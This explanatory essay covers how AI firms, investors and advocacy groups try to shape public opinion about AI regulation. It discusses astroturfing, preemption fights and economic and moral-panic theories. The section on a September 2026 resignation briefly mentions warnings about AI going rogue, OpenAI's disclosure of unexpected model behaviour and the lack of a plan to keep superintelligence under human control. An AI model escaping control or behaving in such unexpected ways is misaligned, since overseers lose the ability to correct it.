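# How companies and advocates try to shape public opinion about AI to influence regulation

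## What manufacturing public opinion means, and who wants which AI rules

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), their investors, their rivals and advocacy groups all pay to influence how the public feels about the technology, because legislators consider public opinion when they decide which rules to pass. Much of this is ordinary persuasion, but some of it is pretence, and the two can be hard to tell apart. In February 2026 Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to an industry-backed political fund, announced a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots advocates", according to Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026). Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* traced the list mainly to advertisements that had cost the group over half a million dollars.

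The half a million supporters on Build American AI's list appear to be real people, and nobody forged their names. Whether the group found these supporters or manufactured them depends on what "manufactured" means, because critics use the word for everything from buying airtime to inventing people.

### The vocabulary

Astroturfing, named after a brand of artificial grass, means disguising a campaign that an interested party organises or pays for as spontaneous action by ordinary citizens. A front group is an organisation that looks independent but does not openly name the party that created, funds or directs it. A sockpuppet is an online account whose operator pretends to be someone else. All three mislead people about who is speaking, though the message itself may be true.

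The AI industry uses two common kinds of American political spending group, super PACs and dark-money groups. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must name its donors and may not coordinate with candidates. A dark-money group is a nonprofit, usually organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, that can pay for political messages without publicly naming its donors. Leading the Future is a super PAC whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Build American AI is its 501(c)(4) offshoot. When the nonprofit launched, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* reported that the super PAC would spend on the midterm races and the nonprofit would run advertisements about legislation.

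Two more terms concern the campaigns' aims. Regulatory capture occurs when rules serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, instead of the public. Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A preemption clause can set a ceiling, which stops states from going further than Congress did, or a floor, which allows stricter state laws. Much of the 2026 fight over AI law is about whether Congress should set a ceiling or a floor.

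### Three tests

To judge whether a campaign is manufacturing public opinion, it helps to ask separately whether it discloses its sponsor, whether its messengers would hold the view without being paid, and whether its claimed supporters are real and committed. A campaign can pass one of these tests and fail another.

They also call for different evidence. Financial filings and the small print on an advertisement can show who the sponsor is. The best evidence of what the messenger believes is usually what the person wrote before receiving the money. Supporters show commitment by doing things that take time or effort, such as spending an evening at a council meeting, much more than by typing an email address into a web form.

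Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) reported that Meta's chief executive posted a video in July 2026 in which the company asked viewers to "Call us optimists, call us dreamers" and suggested that others in the field were selling fear. The video is one-sided and serves Meta's interests, but it is an openly signed advertisement, and viewers know that a company speaks well of its own products. Meta did not pass it off as the work of a citizens' movement. Spending ten times as much on the video might bring it ten times as many viewers, which could be a decent argument for spending limits, but those viewers would still know that the message came from Meta.

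A foundation grant is a less obvious case. Suppose a foundation that worries about AI catastrophe gives money to a group whose founders had argued for years that AI might cause one. If both publish the grant, the sponsor is not hidden, and the founders held their belief before they got the money. The grant pays for more staff, more reports, and more people available when a journalist calls. But the foundation also chooses which sincere people get this support, so a reader who counts twenty separate voices may be hearing one funder's selection. That is real influence, and readers should be told about it. Justen does this at the start of *A guide to the AI tribes*, disclosing that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Justen's employer, takes money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that is "a major player in this story". The same reasoning applies to an economist who disliked regulation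 all along and later accepts a grant from a technology firm.

A client who buys an undisclosed paid post is paying for the concealment. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, quotes reporting in WIRED that marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to amplify Build American AI's messages. An influencer who took such a fee might sincerely agree with the script, but followers who did not know about the fee would still take the video for the unprompted opinion of someone they trust. With a clear label, the same video would be much closer to Meta's advertisement.

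A sockpuppet fails all three tests. The operator may believe every word, but the nurse or laid-off programmer in the profile does not exist, so the experience offered as evidence is made up. If one operator runs fifty such accounts, the apparent crowd is made up too.

Build American AI's list falls somewhere between grassroots and fake. The nonprofit's link to Leading the Future is public, but it does not have to disclose its other donors. The names on the list seem genuine, but it is unknown how committed those people are.

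### Who paid, and whether it is true

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim true or false by its source. If a tobacco company announces the date of an election, its motives have no bearing on whether the date is right. The three tests above concern a campaign's honesty, not the truth of its claims, since a sockpuppet can post an accurate statistic and a sincere volunteer with no funding can be badly mistaken about AI.

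Funding affects how strongly a speaker's statement counts as evidence. Suppose a company's spokesman would call a new model safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it were not. A listener who thought the model had a 50% chance of being safe should raise that estimate only to about 51% after hearing the spokesman call it safe, because he would probably have said so anyway. Suppose instead that an evaluator with nothing at stake would say "safe" 95% of the time for a safe model and 20% of the time for an unsafe one. The same statement from the evaluator should raise the listener's estimate to about 83%. The listener should therefore treat a paid statement as weak evidence for its claim, but not as evidence that the claim is false.

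Funding therefore matters most when the audience has to take something on trust, such as a modelling assumption, unpublished data or a personal story. It also matters when the sponsor could have shelved an unwelcome result. It matters much less when anyone can check the claim.

One document from the fight over federal preemption of state AI rules contains both a forecast that rests on its publisher's assumptions and a count that anyone can check. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated in November 2025 that a federal override of state AI rules would leave the federal budget about $600 billion better off by 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue, which CCIA's economist attributes to faster AI adoption. The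 estimate therefore depends heavily on whether CCIA's assumption about adoption is too high. CCIA also counted 1,134 AI bills before state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Anyone with access to legislative records can repeat that count, so it hardly matters who paid for it.

The same applies to warnings. Anthropic, which sells some of the most capable models, warns that such models could help someone build a biological weapon. The company has a commercial interest in how governments respond, which is a good reason to ask for the test results but not to assume they would show no such risk.

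### The fight over state laws

Congress has not passed a general law on advanced AI, but some states have. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. Most of the industry would prefer a single set of national rules, but its attempts to get one have gone badly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That December the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court.

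In June 2026 two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development in return for federal audits of the leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) described fierce opposition from labour unions and consumer advocates. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September Senate negotiators were still discussing an override of state laws, along with a legal duty on developers to design against catastrophic risks and a government power to block unsafe models, according to a Reuters report relayed by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.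 By November Trahan had rewritten the House bill's preemption clause to set only a minimum standard, which states could exceed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious federal bills on 4 December. All three would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws.

Companies can want preemption in good faith. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that Congress has tended to preempt once conflicting state laws had started to multiply but before they were deeply entrenched. It also found that differences between states were not usually enough without a national market in which the gains from scale outweighed the benefits of local choice. So besides pointing to a "patchwork" of state laws, the AI industry needs to show that it forms such a market.

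### Who wants what

The large developers want different rules. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares five of them and finds that their most consequential disagreement is over slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced models. Anthropic wants a government agency with the power to block a release. Google proposes that developers certify their own models to an industry-funded body under federal oversight. OpenAI wants federal testing but has not addressed whether a bad result should halt a release. Meta rejects any review before release, arguing that the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month.

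The companies also disagree over preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Anthropic (2026) would accept it only after Congress had enacted rules at least as strict as the company's own proposals, and only for the functions those rules cover. Complying with the rules would not protect a company from lawsuits under state law. OpenAI (2026) also wants a federal framework first, which would then preempt state laws on the same risks. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, urges states to copy one another's laws in the meantime, an approach the essay calls "reverse federalism". *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026) compares that essay with the work of a super PAC that OpenAI's president helps to fund, which is trying to override the states. Because a company and its president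 can want different things, their positions need to be listed separately.

The differences show in particular bills. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reported that Anthropic disagreed with the other large firms over a Massachusetts proposal that would have made big developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

| Party | What it wants in 2026 |
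|---|---|
| Anthropic | State laws stay unless a strict federal law replaces them; independent evaluators; power to block dangerous models; tight chip export controls |
| OpenAI | Matching state laws now, preemption later; federal testing; independent audits |
| Google | Industry-funded standards body; voluntary audits; existing law for everyday uses of AI |
| Microsoft | Licences for the most capable models and the data centres that train them (a 2023 proposal) |
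| Meta | No review before release; chip export controls stay; faster building of data centres |
| Investors and startups behind Leading the Future | One federal standard in place of state rules, with its contents left open |
| Chip makers, above all Nvidia | Preemption of state laws; looser export controls |
| Safety groups | Compulsory testing; power to block models; developer liability; usually tight export controls |
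| Child-safety groups | Age checks, parental controls and liability for chatbots that harm minors |
| Unions | No freeze on state laws; protection for workers whom AI monitors or replaces |
| Opponents of data centres | Local consent, public contracts, no extra cost on household electricity bills |

Several of these parties could make deals with one another. In June the White House and Congress were discussing limits on some state AI laws in return for support on child online safety legislation, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). Such a deal would give child-safety groups a federal law, but they might lose the state officials who enforce the existing ones. During the talks, a coalition of states subpoenaed OpenAI.

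Data centres have made the dispute over AI more local. *No AI money in politics*, a petition on the organising site Action Network, accuses rural politicians of signing secrecy agreements and approving data centres without residents' consent, and asks candidates to refuse Leading the Future's money. Build American AI has responded with its own campaign, starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

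Support for chip export controls, the federal limits on selling advanced processors to countries such as China, comes from groups that usually disagree. Meta opposes most of what safety groups ask for, but it sides with many of them on these controls. Platformer points out that the controls give Meta's openly downloadable models an advantage over Chinese rivals. Safety groups that support the controls mostly do so because they fear a race to build dangerous systems. Nvidia, which makes the chips, has argued for looser limits. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) also lists Nvidia among the companies lobbying Congress to preempt state AI rules.

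## Economic theory: why anyone pays for public fear or enthusiasm

Nvidia can estimate how much more it would earn from looser export limits on its chips, but few voters could say how much those limits cost or save them. Since the 1960s, economists have used this kind of imbalance to explain a good deal of regulation. Their theories also suggest when it is worth paying to make the public more afraid or more hopeful.

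### A few large winners, many small losers

Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, argued that people who share an interest will not necessarily act together to pursue it. Suppose a rule moves $500 million a year from 100 million households to five firms. Each household loses $5 and each firm gains $100 million. A household that spends a weekend fighting the rule gives up more than $5 worth of time and barely changes the odds. If other people defeat the rule, the household gets its $5 back anyway. Every household can sensibly wait for the others, so none of them fights the rule even if all 100 million oppose it. But any one of the firms could spend $20 million on lobbying and come out far ahead, even if the other four paid nothing.

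Olson argued that large groups organise only when someone compels the members to contribute or offers them a separate benefit for joining. Small groups can organise without either, though the biggest member tends to pay more than its share. If that is right, most of the money in a fight over regulation should come from a few firms with a lot at stake, while smaller firms on the same side benefit without paying.

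Olson thought the theory "not particularly useful" for studying philanthropic and religious groups, whose members may want something other than a private return. But it helps explain how such causes get started. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, a small subgroup may benefit enough from a shared good to pay for it without the rest. A single rich donor who cares intensely about a cause can play this role. So even a sincere mass cause will often need a patron, and finding one behind a campaign is poor evidence that the campaign is fake.

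Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) turned this into a theory of what industries want from the state. According to ProMarket (2021), an economics publication, Stigler took from Olson the idea that compact groups of producers organise better than consumers do. The state can force people to pay and stop them from trading, which no firm can do alone. Stigler listed four favours that an industry might seek: cash, barriers against new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products or help complementary ones, and fixed prices. The drawback of cash is that it attracts new firms, which then claim a share. American oil refiners, for example, had import quotas that cost consumers about $5 billion a year. Cash payments of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the industry, but the refiners would have had to share them with every newcomer.

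Voters tolerate these favours to industry, on Stigler's account, because they vote rarely and on hundreds of issues at once, so they have little reason to study oil quotas. A politician who refuses ten industries makes ten determined enemies and wins few grateful voters. In return for favours, an industry provides the votes and resources that parties need. Its contribution includes what Stigler called "expensive programs to educate (or uneducate)" people in the affected industries. A campaign to change how the general public feels about AI extends the same logic to a bigger audience.

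In "The Theory of Economic Regulation", Stigler concluded that industries usually acquire their regulation and that it mainly benefits them. His article became the standard reference for regulatory capture, although he never uses that phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

The theory predicts that rules will follow the interests of organised producers, and Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them, and where railways specialised in long hauls and so had less to lose from road competition. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler also tested the theory on when states began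 to license various occupations, but conceded that those results were "not robust".

A critique in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a milder version of the theory that the economist Sam Peltzman later offered, in which a rule can do some good on balance and still favour big firms. Large drug companies can afford to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective much more easily than small ones, and the costs of the Dodd-Frank banking rules of 2010 led many small banks to exit. So showing that a rule helps large firms does not show that the public would be better off without it.

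### Bootleggers and Baptists

When Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed regulations for the US government in the 1970s, he expected businesses to welcome help in getting rid of expensive ones, but some were afraid that the reviewers would succeed. His *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains why, starting with laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked them too, because their legal competitors had to close one day a week. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer.

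The two groups need not meet or approve of each other. The Baptists give the politician a respectable public reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers have a financial reason to help it pass. Lee adds in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to win the ban without the Baptists. One reason to pay for public feeling, then, is that a firm that wants a profitable rule may get more from helping the people who already want it for other reasons than from arguing for it in its own name. The same applies to light regulation, where someone who sincerely expects AI to cure diseases is a useful ally for a company that wants to avoid safety tests.

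The best place to test the theory is in the details of a rule, where the interests of Baptists and bootleggers differ. A Baptist might happily support a law against drinking on Sundays, but a bootlegger would not, because it would drive away customers. The bootlegger explanation becomes more plausible if a company supports a rule only as long as the draft suits its business, and less plausible if the company still supports the rule after an amendment that costs it money.

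Almost any rule makes money for someone, though, so a critic who looks hard enough can usually find a bootlegger, even one who contributed nothing to the campaign. Finding one also doesn't show whether the Baptists are right.

### Raising rivals' costs

A company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule hurts its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until its rivals quit, hoping to profit later. A rule that raises rivals' production costs can increase the firm's profits immediately, because rivals cut output and the price rises, even if none of them closes. In the model, a dominant firm profits if the rule raises the price it can charge for its existing output by more than it raises its own average cost.

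The effect of a rule depends heavily on its design. Suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer a fixed $10 million a year. That is 0.05% of revenue for a firm with $20 billion in revenue, but 50% for a firm with $20 million. Suppose also that each firm keeps 50 cents of every dollar of sales after the direct cost of serving the customer. The small firm then keeps $10 million a year, and complying with the rule uses all of it, leaving nothing for salaries or rent. Unless investors cover the loss, the firm closes.

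The large firm needs $20 million in new sales to earn back its $10 million. That is 0.1% of its revenue, or all the business of one small rival. If the rule closes ten such rivals and the large firm picks up half their customers, it gains $100 million in sales and keeps $50 million of that, which leaves it $40 million better off after paying for the rule. But if every small firm can afford to stay open, the large firm loses $10 million.

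The cost of complying with a rule is often fixed, meaning it doesn't rise with sales, so it gives a rival that stays in the market no direct reason to raise its price. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) shows that a firm can profit from raising every firm's fixed costs equally, and sometimes even from raising its own by more than its rivals', but the gain comes from driving a rival out or keeping one from entering.

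If the rule instead exempts every developer with less than $500 million in revenue, the large firm still pays $10 million, but the small firms pay nothing and none of them closes. If customers worth $20 million move to the exempt firms, the large firm loses another $10 million. A large firm that cares only about profit should now oppose the rule, and the small firms should be indifferent or mildly in favour. This reverses the earlier prediction, although the safety requirement is the same. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which cover only the largest developers, are closer to this second version.

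The exemption still leaves a small obstacle to growth near the threshold. A developer that grows from $490 million to $510 million in revenue keeps an extra $10 million, then spends all of it on compliance. Large firms might also use a rule against one another, but $10 million is too little to hurt a rival with billions in revenue. The rule would have to impose a heavier burden, such as a long delay before each release, and the delay would have to hurt the firm asking for it less than it hurt rivals.

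Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, add that future competitors are the easiest target. An established rival will spend heavily to defeat a rule that threatens its profits, whereas a company not yet in the market has less to lose and will fight less hard. The theory therefore predicts that large firms will favour fixed costs that apply to everybody and resist exemptions for newcomers. They will not always succeed, because, as Stigler noticed, small firms have more weight in politics than in the market. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily input and the largest only 3.8%.

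### Why lobby through the public?

A company that wants a rule can ask legislators for it directly, which political scientists call inside lobbying, or appeal to the public, which they call outside lobbying. In *Outside Lobbying*, Kollman (1998) interviewed more than ninety interest-group leaders and policymakers and found that group leaders appeal to the public largely to demonstrate popular support. An opinion poll can show a legislator that 70% of voters favour a rule, but it may not show whether any of them would change their vote over it. If a group persuades thousands of people in the district to telephone, the legislator learns that some voters care about the rule.

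Legislators can learn about public opinion from such a campaign because it is easier to run when people already agree with it. A group with an unpopular demand has to spend more for each call and may do better in private meetings. Kollman tested this in a dissertation on the same subject by comparing the positions of more than 60 interest groups with opinion polls. Groups that generally agreed with the public did more outside lobbying. But a campaign can also create the concern it is supposed to reveal. A legislator who sees more worried constituents after a month of frightening advertisements cannot easily tell how much they would have worried anyway.

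A cheaper tactic is to fake constituents' effort. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Astroturf*, quote a public relations man describing how callers asked people to write to their representatives, offered to write the letters for them, and then varied the stationery, stamps and envelopes. Politicians can normally infer from a letter that a constituent cared enough to write it, but the firm had done the writing here.

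Lyon and Maxwell modeled when influencing public opinion is worthwhile. A legislator must set a rule without knowing whether a product does slight or serious harm, and thinks the two equally likely. Slight harm calls for a lax rule and serious harm for a strict one, so an uninformed legislator chooses something in between. The firm cannot inform the legislator, because it would ask for the lax rule either way. A citizens' group that leans towards business and knows the truth can, provided that campaigning takes money and time. If it took neither, the group would always campaign and the legislator would learn nothing. Because it takes both, the group campaigns only when the harm is slight and a strict rule would be a serious mistake. The legislator can then infer slight harm from a campaign and serious harm from its absence.

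Now suppose the firm discovers that the harm is serious. It can secretly pay the group to campaign anyway, and the group will accept less than the full cost of the campaign because it prefers lax rules. Without the payment, the group would stay silent and the firm would face the strict rule. In the invented figures below, the lax rule costs the firm $4 million, the middling rule $16 million and the strict rule $36 million, while the payment is $5 million.

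| What the legislator believes | Rule | Firm's total cost | Result of paying the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The campaign is genuine | Lax | $9 million | Saves $27 million |
| The firm may have paid for it | Middling | $21 million | Saves $15 million |
| The firm certainly paid for it | Strict | $41 million | Loses $5 million |

Even when legislators are suspicious, the firm still fakes campaigns, because staying silent would bring the strict rule. But when the harm really is slight, their suspicion means that a genuine campaign wins only the middling rule, which costs the firm $12 million more than the lax one. Averaged over both cases, faking saves the firm $13.5 million while legislators believe every campaign, but only $1.5 million once they expect some to be fake. If the payment were more than $8 million, the firm would be better off on average if nobody could fake a campaign. The same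 reasoning applies to a company that secretly pays for alarm because it wants a strict rule for its competitors.

Compulsory disclosure puts the firm in the bottom row of the table, where paying the group wastes money. Lyon and Maxwell find that, because investigating campaigns also costs money, legislators gain from compulsory disclosure even when their investigations would have deterred the faking. Early drafts of the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 required firms to report spending on artificial grassroots campaigns, but Congress passed the act without that requirement.

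Disclosure is "not a panacea", as Lyon and Maxwell put it, because firms can also keep the legislator uninformed by open means. In the example, before anyone knows how serious the harm is, a firm facing an informed legislator has an even chance of paying $4 million or $36 million, an average of $20 million. It would pay only $16 million under the middling rule that an uninformed legislator would choose. One way to keep the legislator uninformed is the "bear hug", in which a firm openly pays a group always to campaign, or never to, so the legislator learns nothing from whether it campaigns. Another is self-regulation, in which the firm reduces the worst possible harm just enough that its critics no longer think a campaign worth the cost. This makes the product safer, but in the model the legislator still ends up worse off than with full information.

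If the model is right, a disclosure law should move some money from secret payments into open grants and voluntary programmes. The part about secrecy is harder to test, because campaigns that stay hidden are missing from the evidence investigators collect.

### A motive for every position

These theories make it too easy to explain a company's choice after the fact. If a large developer supports a safety rule, one can say it wants to burden its rivals, and if it opposes the rule, that it is protecting its profits. If it supports a rule that exempts its rivals, one can say it is trying to head off something stricter, and if it says nothing, that it is free-riding on its trade association. Each of these explanations is sometimes true, but someone who would have accepted any of them has learned nothing from the company's choice.

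Analysts can avoid this problem by working out the prediction from the text of the rule before looking at who supported it. Salop and colleagues proposed such a test: if a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring monopoly profits, one can reject the explanation that its supporters wanted it for that purpose. Rejecting that explanation would not prove that the rule serves the public. A rule that could do both may still serve the public, since the same regulation can help consumers and enrich some producers. Salop and colleagues also admitted that there was little conclusive evidence of firms obtaining health and safety rules purely for profit.

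In the worked example, a large developer's support for the $10 million rule without an exemption fits both greed and sincere concern, so it is weak evidence for either. Support for the version with the exemption is harder to explain by greed, unless someone can name a harsher rule the company hoped to avoid and show that it had a real chance of passing.

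## Moral panic theory and the alarm of September 2026

Economic theory explains why someone might pay to frighten the public, but fear can also spread without anyone paying for it. Since the 1970s, sociologists have studied "moral panics", which are waves of public alarm and hostility out of proportion to the threat. Critics of AI warnings often dismiss them as moral panic or "hysteria". Many did so in September 2026, when a young researcher's resignation from Anthropic drew more than 100 million views within days.

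### What makes an alarm a panic

In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, Cohen (1972) studied the reaction to the Mods and Rockers, two British youth groups who scuffled at seaside resorts in the 1960s. In Cohen's account, a panic begins when people come to see a group or event as a threat to society's values. The mass media stereotype the threat. Editors, bishops and politicians take moral positions on it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. Later the problem fades from view or gets worse. Cohen called the people cast as villains "folk devils".

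In a 1994 book, two other sociologists, Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, set out five criteria for recognising a moral panic: concern (some conduct or event makes people anxious), hostility (people treat those responsible as folk devils), consensus (the reaction is broad and fairly unified), disproportion (people exaggerate the threat) and volatility (the alarm flares up suddenly and may die down as fast). Garland, in *On the concept of moral panic*, treats their book as the standard text on how to recognise a panic. Critcher (2008), in *Moral Panic Analysis*, compares their approach with Cohen's, illustrating Cohen's with the British alarm over mugging in the 1970s and theirs with the American missing-children campaign of the 1980s.

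Goode and Ben-Yehuda also compared three theories of where panics start. In the grassroots theory, ordinary people are already worried, and politicians and journalists voice that worry. In the elite theory, powerful people create the fear deliberately, usually to distract the public from something else. In the interest-group theory, panics start between these two levels, with professional bodies, campaigners or the media, who promote a fear that serves their cause but may also sincerely feel it. Goode and Ben-Yehuda thought the grassroots and interest-group theories worked best together, because interest groups have trouble spreading a fear if the public isn't receptive to it.

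In 2020 the psychologist Amy Orben described a "Sisyphean cycle" of technology panics, named after the Greek king who had to push the same boulder uphill for ever. A new technology spreads and worries people, especially parents. Politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch, repeating old arguments about methods, and before they have good evidence a newer technology arrives and everyone's attention moves to that. One of Orben's examples is a paediatrician's claim in 1941 that more than half the children in a study were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. Orben's complaint is that research comes too late to guide policy, not that the fears are always groundless.

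Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, draws a stronger conclusion. His 2013 article on "technopanics" argued that bad news sells, that some groups gain from inflating threats, and that frightened legislators then restrict technologies before anyone knows whether they are harmful. In his view, the public notices the danger a ban might prevent but not the inventions it stops. He would rather let people adapt to a new technology and deal with harms as they appear.

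### Seven posts and their audience

Jacob Coxon, aged 27, had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On the evening of 8 September, Coxon announced the decision to resign in seven posts on X (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*). In them, Coxon accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself, and of "gambling with our lives".

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger also put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that this reply made the warning "vastly more explosive", and that many people took it for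 either a blunder or "fear marketing" shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

By 10 September Coxon had a Wikipedia article and, according to the headline of Pearl's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (2026), a media tour. National broadcasters also covered Coxon. NPR ran an interview that day, *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (Pierre, Detrow and Jarenwattananon, 2026). A week later, after OpenAI had disclosed six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, Coxon appeared in PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns what may lie ahead* (2026).

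Others had made Coxon's argument before. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four earlier resignations or mass statements since 2023. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Lichtenberg attributes the greater attention to Coxon's warning mainly to timing. By September most Americans opposed a data centre near their homes, so the warning reached people who already disliked the industry.

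Lichtenberg also considers the "availability cascade", a term the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use for a belief that seems more plausible the more often people hear it. In a related model, the information cascade, this can happen even among sensible people. Suppose each person has a private hint about whether AI is dangerous, and each hint is right two times out of three. The first two people both say "dangerous". If the third person's hint points to "safe", it is outnumbered two to one, so that person should also say "dangerous". Everyone after that is in the same position and does the same. Even if a million people agree, their agreement contains no more information than the first two hints did. The crowd may still be right, since a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

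The number of views is therefore very weak evidence about whether Coxon was right. Hubinger's reply is better evidence, because someone who runs alignment research at Anthropic is in a position to know whether the company has a plan. The reply is much weaker evidence for the 10% figure, which is a personal judgement.

### Who was behind the alarm?

Some commentators thought someone must have organized an alarm this large. Welborn (2026), in *Who's Orchestrating The AI-Hysteria Campaign?*, republished an editorial from the site Issues & Insights arguing that there are no accidents in public relations and that the panic therefore "can't be organic". If that reasoning held, every public alarm would be organized, and so would the reaction against this one.

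Goertzel (2026) offered evidence in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, which presents Coxon as a long-standing believer from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people worried about AI. Goertzel is an AI researcher who has long worked on building human-level AI and thinks the fear of it is misguided. Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London "college of political technology", in 2021. In 2022, according to a research group's reading of foundation filings, Coxon received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, a foundation that funds much of the movement. Goertzel concedes that the exact figure is "online gossip at this point".

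If the biography is right, it makes Coxon look more sincere, because the worry came before the job. Coxon also told Axios that the resignation came too early for any Anthropic shares to vest, so Coxon had no profit to gain from promoting the company. Goertzel grants that the fear "seems heartfelt". But the biography also weakens Coxon as a witness, because fear that a researcher brought to the laboratories is weaker evidence of something alarming inside them than fear that developed there.

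The claim about a public relations firm came on 24 September. *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a thread on the forum Free Republic, reproduced a post by the technology publication Pirate Wires. The post said that DEY., a firm representing many prominent safety advocates, had been booking Coxon's interviews, although Coxon had denied working with any third party. One unnamed source said that DEY. had also booked Nate Soares, a well-known safety advocate, in advance for interviews that coincided with the resignation.

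Almost anyone whose post reached 100 million views would need help with interview requests, so it would be unremarkable for a firm to start helping afterwards, but booking Soares in advance would suggest that other people knew the date and had prepared for it. If Coxon already had the firm's help when denying it, the denial was misleading about who was behind the publicity, though not about what Coxon believed. Both claims rest on anonymous sources. The newsletter Interconnects gives a different account, in which Coxon "stumbled into this new powder keg" with no idea of what would follow.

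Both accounts could be partly true, since a planned announcement can get far more attention than its planners expected. Publicists can get a guest onto television, but their work does not easily explain why this post had about 28 times as many views as Leike's.

### The campaign against the alarm

The reaction against the alarm started almost at once. Critics on X called the warnings a "psyop", a covert effort to manipulate the public. President Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX". The White House shared a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism".

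In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) tried to find out where this reaction came from. The article appeared in Model Republic, a publication of The Midas Project, an advocacy group critical of OpenAI. With the help of AI tools, Johnston searched X by keyword, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts promoting the argument. Johnston then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack and charted how often each appeared. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and arguing that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary.

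Each line of attack was old, and each spiked immediately after the resignation. Much of the posting came from accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political operatives. They included the super PAC Leading the Future, its backer Andreessen Horowitz and two other advocacy groups, Innovation Council Action and Alliance for the Future. Johnston concluded that critics who accused the safety movement of running a concerted, funded campaign were doing much the same.

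Johnston also conceded that many well-funded groups work hard to put AI risk in front of the public, and that they deserve scepticism too. Johnston further acknowledged that some of the most frequent posters, including the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams, had no known industry ties. A few, such as Jim Stewartson, were on the left and dismissed the fears as industry hype.

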